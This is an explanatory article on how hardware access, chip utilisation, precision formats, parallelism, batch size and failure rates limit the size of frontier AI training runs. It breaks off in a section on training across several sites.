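# GPU clusters and compute budgets at frontier AI labs: how access to hardware limits the size of training runs

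## Chips, training runs and how computing power is counted

A GPU cluster is a large group of processors wired together to run as one machine. The companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are called frontier labs, and they depend on these clusters at every stage of their work. A lab's compute budget is the amount of computing it can obtain in a given period, which it must divide among training new models, running experiments and serving customers. A training run, the long computation that produces a model, can take up much of the budget for weeks or months. Forecasters often treat hardware supply as the limit on the size of these runs. For example, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, turns a projection of chip supply into an upper limit on the size of a run.

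### What the chips do

A current AI model consists mostly of parameters, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model gives good output. Running or training the model consists almost entirely of multiplying large tables of numbers and adding up the results. An accelerator is a chip designed for this arithmetic. It has many arithmetic units working in parallel, fast memory that holds the parameters, and links for exchanging results with other chips. Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units, after their original use) are the best known. Google designs its own accelerators, called TPUs, and Amazon has the Trainium series. One addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers counts as one FLOP (floating-point operation), and FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs a chip performs each second.

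Making a model takes two main stages, described in Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. In post-training, developers tune it to follow instructions and to improve at particular tasks, such as writing code. One form of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Inference means running a trained model to get output, such as answers to customers' requests. Reinforcement learning also relies on inference to produce its attempts, which is why it uses hardware so differently from pretraining.

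Training compute is the total number of operations (FLOP) used to train one model. Forecasters track it because it correlates with ability. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found, across models of many sizes, that loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, falls as a smooth power of training compute. The exponent was about 0.05, so ten times the compute lowered the loss by roughly 11%. Training compute has also grown steadily, by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010 according to Epoch AI, and outsiders can often estimate it when a lab discloses little else. Regulators use it for similar reasons. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) use 10^23 FLOP as part of the test for whether a model is general-purpose, although, as the law firm Slaughter and May noted,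 the Commission calls the measure an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". The scaling law holds for a fixed training method. Better methods achieve the same ability with fewer operations, so the same FLOP total does not indicate the same ability in 2020 and 2026.

### The compute identity

The amount of training compute that a group of chips delivers follows from four factors:

training compute = number of chips × on-paper FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

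Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical peak speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. Suppose a lab runs 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 100 days. Each H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, so the cluster's peak is about 9.89 × 10^19 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, it does 3.96 × 10^19 FLOP/s of useful work. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, that comes to about 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

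Because the factors multiply, a lab can make up for less of one with more of another. In theory, half as many chips running for twice as long provide the same total compute. Epoch AI attributed past growth in training compute to more chips, faster chips and longer runs. It found only a slight upward trend in utilisation among the 22 models for which that figure was known.

Utilisation stays well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory, results from other chips, or failed machines to restart. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its model database, gives a typical range of 30 to 50% for large runs. Meta reached 38 to 43% when training the largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 H100s. Newer designs can fall below this range. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection reports a pretraining utilisation of 21%, or 18% after counting restarts.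 At 21%, the 100,000 chips in the example would deliver 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, about half the earlier answer.

Low utilisation can change which model is worth training. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) compares a handful of designs trained on 64 GPUs. Ranking them by loss gives a different order when each gets the same number of useful operations than when each gets the same amount of hardware time, because some designs keep the chips busier than others. The test was small, but the distinction applies to any lab that is short of chips, because its limit is hardware time.

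### Estimating pretraining from the model

A second estimate needs no knowledge of the hardware:

pretraining compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Kaplan and colleagues derived the 6 by counting operations. In the forward pass, the model processes a token by multiplying each parameter by some value and adding the product to a running sum, which is two operations per parameter. The backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change to reduce the error, takes about twice as many, bringing the total to six. The count leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones. In a standard model that work is small as long as the text is much shorter than twelve times the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model). Twelve times a width of 8,192 is about 98,000 tokens, so the formula underestimates the computation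 needed to train such a model on texts that are each a million tokens long.

The largest version of Llama 3 has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pretrained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, that comes to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the figure Meta reported. At 40% utilisation, 16,000 H100s would need about 70 days to do that much computation.

For mixture-of-experts models, the calculation counts only active parameters, because these models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses 23.4 billion for any one token. With 23.8 trillion training tokens, that gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the total parameter count would overstate the compute by a factor of 21. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) has more parameters than Llama 3's largest model, at 550 billion, and Nvidia trained it on more tokens, but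 it took only about a sixth of the pretraining compute because only 55 billion parameters are active.

Reinforcement learning falls outside the formula. Generating an attempt takes about two operations per active parameter per token, and each adjustment to the model may use a great many attempts. Reflection ran this stage for Beam on 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips over four weeks and generated more than 100 million attempts. If all the chips were in use throughout, their rated 8-bit speed would allow 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP over the period, and reinforcement learning would have used more compute than pretraining at only 3% utilisation. An estimate of Beam's training compute based on parameters and tokens alone could therefore miss more than half of it.

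Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* described two methods, one that counts operations and one that works from the hardware used. Epoch prefers to count operations where it can, because the hardware method usually involves a guess at utilisation. A "confident" entry in its database may still be off by a factor of three in either direction, and a "speculative" one by a factor of 31. Epoch classed its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 as speculative.

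A model's training compute figure also depends on what is counted. The European Commission tells developers to include the compute used to generate synthetic training data, even data they discarded, but to exclude exploratory experiments and the training of any larger model whose outputs were used to train the new one. A lab can therefore use far more compute to develop a model than its training compute figure includes.

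### Fewer bits, more operations

Chips store each number in a fixed number of bits. Using fewer bits makes the numbers less precise, but the circuits are smaller and there is less data to move, so the same chip can do more operations per second. An H100's theoretical peak speed doubles from 989 to 1,979 trillion FLOP/s when it switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. The H100 has no 4-bit mode, but the next generation, Blackwell, has one. Nvidia's specifications for the GB200 version work out to 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 trillion FLOP/s per chip at 16, 8 and 4 bits.

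Lower precision speeds up actual training by much less than the chips' rated speeds suggest. Nvidia's *Using NVFP4 Low-Precision Model Training for Higher Throughput Without Losing Accuracy* reports that models with 8 billion parameters trained on Blackwell chips 1.33 times as fast at 8 bits as at 16 bits, and 1.59 times as fast at 4 bits. The rated gains were twofold and fourfold, so utilisation fell from about half at 16 bits to about a third at 8 bits and a fifth at 4 bits. The main reason is that lower precision speeds up only the large multiplications. If these take half of the time and become four times as fast, the whole job takes 62.5% as long, a speedup of 1.6 times.

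The table applies these results to 100,000 chips running for 100 days. The last column starts from 40% utilisation at 16 bits and then uses Nvidia's measured gains. The H100 figure assumes that the Blackwell result also holds for that chip.

| Chip and format | Paper speed per chip (trillion FLOP/s) | Total if utilisation stayed at 40% | Total with measured gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 989 | 3.4 × 10^26 | 3.4 × 10^26 |
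| H100, 8-bit | 1,979 | 6.8 × 10^26 | 4.5 × 10^26 |
| Blackwell (GB200), 16-bit | 2,500 | 8.6 × 10^26 | 8.6 × 10^26 |
| Blackwell (GB200), 8-bit | 5,000 | 1.7 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^27 |
| Blackwell (GB200), 4-bit | 10,000 | 3.5 × 10^27 | 1.4 × 10^27 |

Even the measured gains may overstate the benefit of training in 4 bits. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), which describes the training of a small language model, puts the benefit of a 4-bit recipe at about 20% over 16-bit. The gain is limited partly because no one trains entirely in 4 bits. Nvidia's engineers found that their models failed to train unless some layers stayed at 16 bits. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, the largest 4-bit pretraining run that Nvidia knew of in June 2026, the company kept the last 15% of the network and several other components at higher precision. Quality fell only slightly. When engineers switched parts of that run back to 16 bits, the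 training loss differed by less than 0.4% on average.

Both Epoch AI and the European Commission count every operation equally, whatever its precision. A lab that switches to a lower-precision format can therefore report a larger total from the same chips in the same time. New formats have taken three to four years to become widespread in the past, according to Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025). Epoch AI says in the *Methodology* for its data center database that, to the best of its knowledge, most frontier runs now use 8-bit numbers.

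### The H100-equivalent

Labs use many kinds of chip, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. One H100-equivalent is a theoretical speed of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. A Blackwell chip in a GB200 system counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents, and Amazon's Trainium2 counts as about 0.66.

Careless conversion easily produces errors of a factor of two. Nvidia lists the H100's 8-bit speed as 3,958 trillion operations per second, but that figure applies only with "sparsity", which lets the chip skip half the multiplications because one of the numbers is zero. Training runs rarely use sparsity, so the figure needs halving. Chip names can cause the same error. A GB200 is a module with two GPUs, but people in the industry who speak of 50,000 GB200 chips usually mean 50,000 GPUs.

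Even when the arithmetic is correct, the unit has a deeper problem because it describes a chip by only one number. The figures below come from Nvidia's specifications, including those for the GB300 and for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Speeds are in trillion FLOP/s without sparsity.

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 1,979 | none | 80 GB | 1 |
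| Blackwell (GB200) | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 186 GB | 2.5 |
| Blackwell Ultra (GB300) | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | about 280 GB | 2.5 |
| Rubin | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 288 GB | 8.8 |

The GB200 and GB300 chips get the same rating, although the GB300 has 50% more memory. A Rubin chip matches almost nine H100s in 8-bit training but only four in 16-bit training, so 100,000 Rubin chips could count as either 880,000 or 400,000 H100-equivalents.

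Memory speed matters most when a model generates text, because the chip must read every active parameter from memory to produce a token. In an 8-bit format, each parameter takes up one byte and needs two operations per token. An H100 can perform about 590 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so its arithmetic units are idle some of the time unless it works on about 300 texts at once. Rubin reads memory 5.7 times as fast as an H100, which may be the better comparison for inference and much of reinforcement learning.

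The unit also leaves out networking. An H100 server typically links eight GPUs at full speed, while a GB200 rack links 72, each at twice the H100's rate. So 40,000 GB200 chips and 100,000 H100s would not train a large model equally well, even though they have about the same rating.

### Sites, systems, fleets and who controls them

Reports of "the largest cluster" can refer to a site, a training system or a lab's fleet. A site is one or more neighbouring data center buildings. A training system is a set of chips connected by a network fast enough for them to train one model together. A site may hold one training system, several or none. A lab's fleet is all the chips it can use, everywhere and for every purpose. The number of chips in the compute identity includes only those in the training system.

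Analysts sometimes apply the formula to whole sites. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 GPT-4-sized runs a month at 16-bit precision. This is a sound measure of the site's capacity, but it does not show that Microsoft or anyone else could use the whole site for one run 23 times as large.

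The company that owns chips is also often not the lab that uses them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that cloud companies own virtually all the computing capacity of OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab receive theirs from a parent company that has other uses for it. Contracts for particular sites are often secret, so an outsider who has counted the chips in a building may still not know which lab uses them. The chips that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to run labs' models for their own customers are hard to assign to anyone, and a lab may be unable to move them to research. Epoch estimates that including or excluding this capacity changes its figures for OpenAI and Anthropic by around 10 to 25%.

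### The argument that hardware limits training runs

With these terms, the case for hardware as the limit on training runs has four premises.

1. A training run needs one training system. The chips have to combine their results continually, so chips elsewhere in the fleet add nothing unless the links to them are fast enough.
2. Large training systems take a long time to obtain. A lab that wants a bigger run this year has to make do with systems that someone began to plan and build earlier.
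3. A run cannot usefully last indefinitely. Chips and methods improve while it is under way, and past some point a lab would do better to start later with the improved ones. *Empirical Evidence Against the Longest Training Run* describes and tests a version of this idea that Epoch AI published in 2022, in which a developer with a fixed release date picks the starting date that buys the most computing for its money.
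4. Chips in a run are lost to other uses. While it lasts they cannot serve customers or run experiments.

These premises should imply that access to hardware limits the size of a training run. The first two fix the number of chips and their rated speed, and the third limits how long they run. Utilisation cannot exceed 100%, so the total computation, which is the product of these quantities, has a maximum. The fourth premise sets no physical limit, but it gives a lab a reason to use less than that maximum.

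Each step of the argument is open to dispute. Better links between sites would enlarge the training system, and a lab that plans far enough ahead may have the chips when it wants them. Even if every premise holds, it follows only that hardware puts an upper limit on the size of a training run. If a lab's largest run uses a tenth of what its best system could deliver, something other than that limit determines the size of its runs. Whether hardware sets the size therefore depends on how close to the limit labs train.

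## When thousands of chips work as one training system

In the compute identity, doubling the number of chips doubles the training compute as long as utilisation stays the same. Keeping utilisation steady gets harder as a training system grows, because the chips depend on each other's results. In each training step, the model processes a batch of text, the backward pass produces suggested changes to the parameters (together called the gradient), and the chips apply them. The next step starts from the new parameters, so no chip can begin it until the others have contributed their results.

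Meta's training schedule for the largest Llama 3 model had 1.2 million steps. At the speed *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports, 16,384 H100s took about six seconds per step with a batch of 16 million tokens. Every GPU had to finish its share of the work and exchange results within those six seconds, step after step for weeks.

### How chips divide a training step

A single H100 cannot hold the model. Its 405 billion parameters take up 810 GB at two bytes each, ten times the chip's memory, and training needs more space for gradients and intermediate results. Engineers therefore combine several methods to divide the model, as well as the training text, among many chips.

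Data parallelism makes several copies of the model, called replicas, and gives each one a different part of the batch. At the end of each step, the replicas add up their gradients. Each replica receives about two numbers per parameter, however many replicas there are. Much of this exchange can happen while the backward pass is still running, so data parallelism tolerates slow links.

Tensor parallelism splits each layer's tables of parameters across chips. Each chip computes a partial answer from its piece, and the chips must add up their partial answers before the next layer can use them. This happens in every layer, in both the forward and the backward pass, so delays on the links between chips quickly leave the chips idle.

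In pipeline parallelism, different groups of chips, called stages, hold different layers, and each stage passes its output to the next. This requires sending very little data, but chips at the end of the pipeline sit idle until the first text arrives. Engineers cut the batch into smaller pieces to keep more of the pipeline busy. With N stages and m pieces, the chips are idle for (N − 1) / (N − 1 + m) of the time under the simplest schedule. Llama 3's training used 16 stages and 16 text sequences per replica, which would leave the chips idle 48% of the time under that schedule. Meta gave each stage several sets of layers, so each piece went through the pipeline more than once. Eight passes would cut the idle share to about 10%.

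Expert parallelism places the sub-networks, or experts, of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips and sends each token to the chips that hold its experts. The traffic is hard to plan for because any chip may need to reach any other.

The formulas below come from *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024), which uses a simplified model made only of large multiplications. P is the number of parameters, L the number of layers, b the number of tokens in a batch, d the model's width and n the number of parts. The last column applies the formulas to Llama 3's layout of 128 replicas, each with 16 pipeline stages of eight chips.

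| Method | What it divides | Numbers received per step, all chips together | Llama 3 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The batch | 2P(n − 1) | 1.0 × 10^14 |
| Tensor | The tables within each layer | 4Lbd(n − 1) | 9.2 × 10^14 |
| Pipeline | The sequence of layers | 2bd(n − 1) | 7.9 × 10^12 |
| Expert | The experts | 2bd(L − 1)(n − 1)/n | not used |

Tensor parallelism produces nine times as much traffic as data parallelism here, although it connects only eight chips at a time. At two bytes per number, each chip receives about 113 GB per step. The links inside an H100 server carry 450 GB/s in each direction, so the transfer takes a quarter of a second. Over Meta's network between servers, at 50 GB/s per chip, it would take 2.3 seconds of a six-second step. The gradient exchange in data parallelism is about 13 GB per chip, which the slower network can carry in a quarter of a second.

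Meta kept tensor parallelism inside each server and used data parallelism across the longest distances. Engineers often keep expert parallelism inside a server too. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes training a mixture-of-experts model on 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips, with each group of experts kept within one eight-chip server.

Meta's chips also became slightly less efficient when it added more of them without enlarging the batch. Going from 8,192 to 16,384 chips halved the number of sequences per replica from 32 to 16, and utilisation fell from 43% to 41%, so doubling the chips made training about 1.9 times as fast. For texts of 131,072 tokens, Meta also split individual texts among chips, and utilisation was 38%.

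### Scale-up domains

A scale-up domain is a group of chips joined by links much faster than the network outside. Its size determines how many chips engineers can use for tensor and expert parallelism before the traffic has to use slower links. In each direction, the links within a GB200 rack are 18 times as fast as 400-gigabit Ethernet, compared with nine times for those within an H100 server. Nvidia's figure of 36 for the GB200 rack compares traffic in both directions within the rack with traffic in one direction over Ethernet.

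| Domain | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 8 | 8 |
| Trainium2 UltraServer | 64 | 42 |
| GB200 rack (NVL72) | 72 | 182 |
| Trainium3 UltraServer | 144 | 183 |
| Vera Rubin rack (NVL72) | 72 | 637 |
| Google TPU 8t pod | 9,600 | about 30,600 |

The Trainium figures come from AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn2 instances and UltraServers* and *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025). The TPU figure is based on the assumption that the chip's 8-bit speed is half its 4-bit speed.

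Google's pod is far larger than the others, but its chips are connected differently. In a GB200 rack, switches connect every chip to every other. A TPU 8t chip has direct links only to its neighbours in a three-dimensional grid, so data for a distant chip has to hop through others. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives a maximum of 16 hops for a grid of 1,024 chips. The grid suits dense models better than mixture-of-experts models, because chips running a dense model mostly exchange data with their neighbours. Trainium2 uses a similar arrangement on a smaller scale. According to AWS, the 16 chips in a server form a two-dimensional grid, and rings connect the matching chips of four servers.

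Nvidia's next step is a larger rack called Kyber, with 144 Rubin Ultra GPUs. According to heise online's *Kyber Rack*, Nvidia first called this system NVL576 because it counted the four pieces of computing silicon in each GPU separately. The number in a product name can therefore be four times the number of GPUs in the domain.

Some evidence suggests that larger domains help in practice. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) measured the training speed of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 685 billion parameters and 256 experts. Training ran at 368 trillion FLOP/s per chip on 1,024 H100s and 1,048 trillion on 256 GB200s. The GB200s were therefore 2.8 times as fast per chip, slightly more than the 2.5 times that the chips' ratings would suggest. But GB300s, which have the same 8-bit rating as GB200s, reached 1,233 trillion, so memory probably accounts for part of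 the gain too. Measured against the chips' rated 16-bit speeds, utilisation was 37% on the H100s, 42% on the GB200s and 49% on the GB300s. Measured against their 8-bit speeds, it was half that. None of these tests used more than 1,024 chips, so they are weak evidence of utilisation on 100,000.

Beyond the domain, the network gets slower in stages. In Meta's Llama 3 cluster, chips within a group of 3,072 could all communicate at full speed, but links between groups had only a seventh of the capacity needed for that. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Meta network that joins several neighbouring buildings. Its delays are seven times as long between racks as within one rack, 15 times as long between zones of a building and 30 times as long between buildings. Meta's engineers put each replica inside one building and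 sent only gradients between buildings. Delays between distant sites are much longer still.

Google's latest network can connect over 134,000 TPU 8t chips, and Gupta and Mugazambi say that Google's software can extend one training cluster to more than a million chips. These figures are design capacities, not reports of actual training runs.

### The largest useful batch

Adding replicas is the simplest way to use more chips, but then either the batch has to grow or each replica gets less text to process. A larger batch helps because the gradient is an estimate from a sample of text, and a larger sample makes it less noisy. Once the noise is low, adding more text to the batch helps little. The batch size at which this starts is called the critical batch size.

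Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula that McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018 for the improvement in loss from one step:

improvement = maximum improvement / (1 + critical batch / batch)

At the critical batch size, each training step makes half the progress it would make with an unlimited amount of text. Doubling the batch from there raises that share to two thirds. The run then needs 25% fewer steps, but each step takes twice the computation, so total compute rises by 50%. A lab that doubled its chips to handle the larger batch would finish only 25% sooner, even if the hardware ran perfectly.

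The critical batch size is larger for larger runs. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) varied model size and training data separately and found that the critical batch grows with the amount of data and hardly at all with the size of the model. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) reached the same conclusion with a different scaling law. The formula fitted to such measurements, as given in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), is:

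critical batch in tokens = 22.91 × (training tokens)^0.47

For Llama 3's 15.6 trillion tokens, this gives a batch of about 36 million tokens, a little over twice the size of Meta's. Meta's run processed 1,024 tokens per chip in each step, and a batch of 36 million would keep that ratio on about 36,000 H100s. On 100,000 chips it would leave only 360 tokens per chip, so engineers would have to spread each replica over more chips. Larger scale-up domains make this easier because they let tensor parallelism use more than eight chips.

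The formula is an extrapolation from much smaller runs and may be too pessimistic. For a run on 10.4 billion tokens, it gives a critical batch of 1.2 million tokens. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) trained on that much data with batches from 256,000 to 2 million tokens, and the best loss varied by only 0.004 at most. The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, also matters. In *Muon* (2025), the Muon optimiser needed 10–15% fewer tokens than AdamW, the usual choice, and its advantage held or grew as batches got larger. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) notes that the critical batch can be hard to locate, because a plot of steps against batch size may have several bends or no clear one.

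Labs can also raise the batch size during a run. The critical batch size is small at first, when the model can learn from almost any text, and grows as training goes on. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) increased the batch size as the critical size grew, and trained a model with one billion parameters to a slightly better loss in 43% fewer steps. Meta had earlier increased the batch size for Llama 3, starting with batches of 4 million tokens and doubling them twice, the second time after training on 2.87 trillion tokens.

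### Minimum step times and network bandwidth

The critical batch size limits how few steps a run needs, and the hardware limits how short each step can be. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used both limits to estimate the largest run that could finish in three months, assuming a batch of 4 million tokens, a model with 100 layers, and 20 training tokens per parameter.

Their absolute limit comes from latency, the delay before a result is available however little data is involved. They measured a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds for a multiplication on an A100, the Nvidia chip before the H100, and allowed the same again for the network. Each layer needs two multiplications in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, all in sequence, so a step through 100 layers takes at least 4 × 100 × 9 microseconds, or 3.6 milliseconds. About 2.2 billion such steps fit in three months. At 4 million tokens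 each, they would cover the data for a model with about 430 trillion parameters, and the training compute would be about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. Adding more chips could not raise this total. Requiring the chips to stay busy as well would lower the limit to a ninth of that, around 3 × 10^30.

Bandwidth, the amount of data that links can carry per second, becomes a limit much earlier. When engineers divide a model among more chips, each chip gets a smaller block of parameters. Halving the block's width and height cuts the arithmetic to a quarter but only halves the traffic, so beyond some point the chip spends more time communicating than calculating. For H100 servers on an ordinary network, each server's block must be at least 26,400 parameters on each side. Each server also needs to process about 590 tokens at a time to keep its memory from becoming the bottleneck. With these minimum sizes, the largest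 efficient run is about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, more than 500 times Llama 3's total. The formulas behind this estimate imply that the run would occupy some 300,000 servers, or 2.4 million H100s.

Larger runs would still be possible, but utilisation would fall. In a fuller simulation, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph defined the limit as the point where utilisation drops below 80% of what a single chip can sustain, and then changed the hardware.

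| H100 system | Limit for dense models (FLOP) | Limit for mixture-of-experts models (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard servers and network | 2 × 10^28 | 7 × 10^28 |
| All delays cut to a tenth | 1 × 10^29 | 7 × 10^28 |
| Server-speed links between all chips | 4 × 10^29 | 7 × 10^29 |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10^31 | 1 × 10^32 |

Hardware has already moved in this direction. Replacing the H100 server in the bandwidth formula with a 72-chip Blackwell rack raises the limit roughly tenfold, to 2 × 10^29. This calculation uses 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth and a 400-gigabit network link for each Blackwell chip.

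The assumed batch size matters just as much, because the limit grows with the square of the batch size divided by the number of layers. Llama 3 already used a batch of 16 million tokens with 126 layers, and using those values for the H100 system also raises the bandwidth limit about tenfold. Future growth in batch size is less certain. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph cautiously assumed that the critical batch size grows as training compute to the power of 1/6. When they used the exponent of 0.33 reported by the Chinese lab DeepSeek, their simulated limit rose to 3 × 10^33. The later finding that the critical batch size grows as data to the power of 0.47 implies a compute exponent between those two, about 0.24, if data grows with the square root of compute.

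Erdil and Schneider-Joseph acknowledge that estimates this sensitive to their inputs could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Still, communication does not seem to firmly limit runs near the size of Llama 3's, or even a hundred times larger. They calculated that a run of 10^30 FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices, so cost could well limit training before bandwidth does. But their model assumes that chips never break down, and breakdowns become a problem at far smaller scales.

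### How often a large run stops

In ordinary synchronous training, one failed chip stops all the others. During 54 days of Llama 3's pretraining, Meta recorded 47 planned interruptions, mostly for maintenance, and 419 unexpected ones. About 78% of the unexpected interruptions had a confirmed or suspected hardware cause, most often a faulty GPU or its memory. The run stopped unexpectedly about every three hours, yet it spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. Only three failures required substantial work by engineers, and software handled the rest.

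Llama 3's training run had 419 interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 chips, or one per chip every 5.8 years. If failures are independent, the average time between interruptions is that figure divided by the number of chips. The table compares Llama 3's rate with two from Salpekar and colleagues, one measured in a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs and one they give for 100,000. The measured rate was 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, and converting it to a rate per chip assumes eight chips per server.

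| Failure rate | Years between interruptions per chip | 16,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 400,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 5.8 | 3.2 hours | 30 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Meta's 32,000-GPU job | 9.5 | 5.2 hours | 50 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Meta's figure for 100,000 GPUs | 3.4 | 1.9 hours | 18 minutes | 4.5 minutes |

Failures matter less if the run can restart quickly. The standard protection is checkpointing, or saving the model's full state to storage at intervals so that training can resume from the last copy. Saving more often reduces lost work but takes more time. Meta built storage for Llama 3 that could absorb 2 TB per second, partly to save more often without long pauses.

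Restarting also takes longer on a larger system. Salpekar and colleagues found that connecting the chips took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. Finding a replacement for a broken machine could take up to five minutes, although keeping spare GPUs on standby cut this sharply. The first step after a restart could take several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds. Recovery on 100,000 GPUs took up to 10 minutes in total. With a failure every 18 minutes, a 10-minute recovery leaves eight minutes for training, or 44% of the time.

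This result depends heavily on the failure rate. The 18-minute figure implies that each chip in the larger system fails almost three times as often as a chip in the 32,000-GPU job. At the smaller job's rate, the same 10-minute recovery would leave 80% of the time for training. But on 400,000 chips, that rate would leave less than a quarter of the time, and at the other two rates the run would hardly progress.

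To avoid restarting everything after a failure, Meta divided the system into 10 to 20 replicas of several thousand GPUs each. When a chip fails, only its replica goes offline while the others continue with a smaller batch. The returning replica copies the current parameters from a healthy one, contributes a gradient of zero for one step, and then trains normally. Because it does not need a copy from storage, the system can save to storage just once every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall after a failure from 10 minutes to three and raised useful training time from 44% to 80%. Because such experiments are expensive, Meta ran only one at this scale. It checked the effect on model quality with 256 GPUs and found no significant harm.

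Reliability has improved at moderate scales. The 32,000-GPU job achieved 95–97% useful time, better than Llama 3, which used half as many chips, and faulty GPU processors fell from the leading cause of interruptions to fourth. By comparison, restarts reduced the output of Reflection's Beam run by about a seventh, judging by its utilisation with and without them. Google is aiming for over 97% useful time with the TPU 8t, according to Vahdat in *Our eighth generation TPUs*, using optical switches that route around broken hardware. It has yet to show a measured result.

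Some faults are harder to deal with because nothing visibly breaks. A chip may produce wrong numbers without reporting an error, or run slowly and hold up thousands of others. In the 32,000-GPU job, Meta traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven machines, and finding the cause took hours to days. One faulty machine had corrupted 32 parameters out of two trillion.

### Reinforcement learning needs looser links

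Most of these limits come from pretraining, where every chip contributes to every step. In reinforcement learning, many of the chips instead generate attempts at tasks, using copies of the model that run independently. If a chip fails, the system loses a few attempts and the other copies keep running.

The copies need new parameters from time to time. A copy of Llama 3's largest model with 8-bit parameters takes up 405 GB and fits on one eight-chip H100 server. Replacing it every ten minutes would require about 0.08 GB/s per chip, about 4% of the average traffic from exchanging gradients in pretraining. The attempts are text, so they use very little bandwidth. Updating less often would reduce traffic further, but more of the attempts would come from an outdated version of the model.

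Within each copy, the links must still be fast, since the chips exchange results in every layer for every token they generate. Google has designed separate hardware for this, the TPU 8i, which Gupta and Mugazambi describe as optimised for post-training and for serving models. It connects up to 1,152 chips, compared with 9,600 in a TPU 8t pod. Data crosses a 1,024-chip group in at most seven hops, where a grid would need up to 16. The chips that update the model from the scored attempts still face the same constraints as in pretraining. But a lab can assign most of its reinforcement learning hardware to generating attempts and spread it over many small systems, so generation can use far more chips than any one training system contains.

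## Training one model across several sites

Meta spread its 100,000-GPU system over several neighbouring buildings, so a training system can be larger than one building. If a system can also span several sites, a lab could combine its chips across them, and the size of its largest site would no longer limit its training runs.

Distance matters because signals take about 5 microseconds to travel each kilometre of optical fibre. The table draws mainly on Epoch AI's October 2025 analysis, *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* A gigabit (Gb) is a billion bits and a terabit (Tb) is a trillion.

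| Connection | One-way delay | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Across a campus, 2 km | 0.01 ms | 400 Gb/s per chip |
| Between nearby sites, 50 km | 0.25 ms | 51 Tb/s per pair of fibres |
| Between regions, 1,000 km | 5 ms | 51 Tb/s per pair of fibres |
| Business internet connection | 100 ms | 10 Gb/s |

A pair of fibres carries only as much data as 128 chips can send at full speed, so two sites have to exchange far less data than the chips inside each site do, whether the sites are 50 or 1,000 km apart. A longer route mainly adds delay and cost, since burying the cable costs about $53,000 per kilometre.

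### Synchronous training over dedicated fibre

One way to train across sites is to keep ordinary synchronous training and extend Meta's layered arrangement so that each replica stays within one site. Each site adds up the gradients from its own replicas and exchanges only the total with the other sites. The calculation is the same as at a single site, so the model should be just as good.

Tensor parallelism would not work between distant sites. It needs about four exchanges per layer in each step, so for the 126 layers of Llama 3's largest model, a 5-millisecond delay per exchange would add at least 2.5 seconds to a six-second step. Data parallelism can work with one exchange per step.

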